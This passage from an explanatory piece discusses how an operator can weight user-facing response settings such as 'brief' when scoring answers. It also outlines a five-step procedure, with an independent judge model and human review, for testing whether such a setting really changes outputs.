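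It could also give each setting a fixed share of the score. If "brief" always counts for 15%, the other criteria divide the remaining 85% in proportion to their weights. Total scores from different requests still wouldn't be comparable, but the tenant could look at each setting separately. She would learn more from "Brief: met in 18 of your last 20 answers" than from an average score, provided the limits were about equally strict.

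A reasonable-looking criterion might still have no effect. "Answers concisely" appears to follow the setting, but a lenient judge might pass every draft. An operator could test for this before offering the setting to anyone:

1. Collect about a hundred varied requests, including some to which the setting shouldn't apply.
2. Turn the setting into a criterion for each one, and count how often the result is missing or unsuitable.
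3. For each request, write a short draft and a long one that are otherwise as similar as possible.
4. Score both drafts with the setting on and off, and check that it favours the short draft where it should and leaves the other verdicts alone.
5. Generate new responses with the setting on and off, and check whether they actually get shorter.

A different model should do the checking in steps 2 and 5, since a model that misunderstood the setting might approve its own mistake. For its video recommendations, Meta uses a judge that plays no part in choosing the videos. Twice a week, the judge makes about 8,000 checks of whether a video matches the interest it was meant to serve. For the tenant's emails, a word count could do part of the checking, but people would need to read some of the drafts to judge whether they are "firm".
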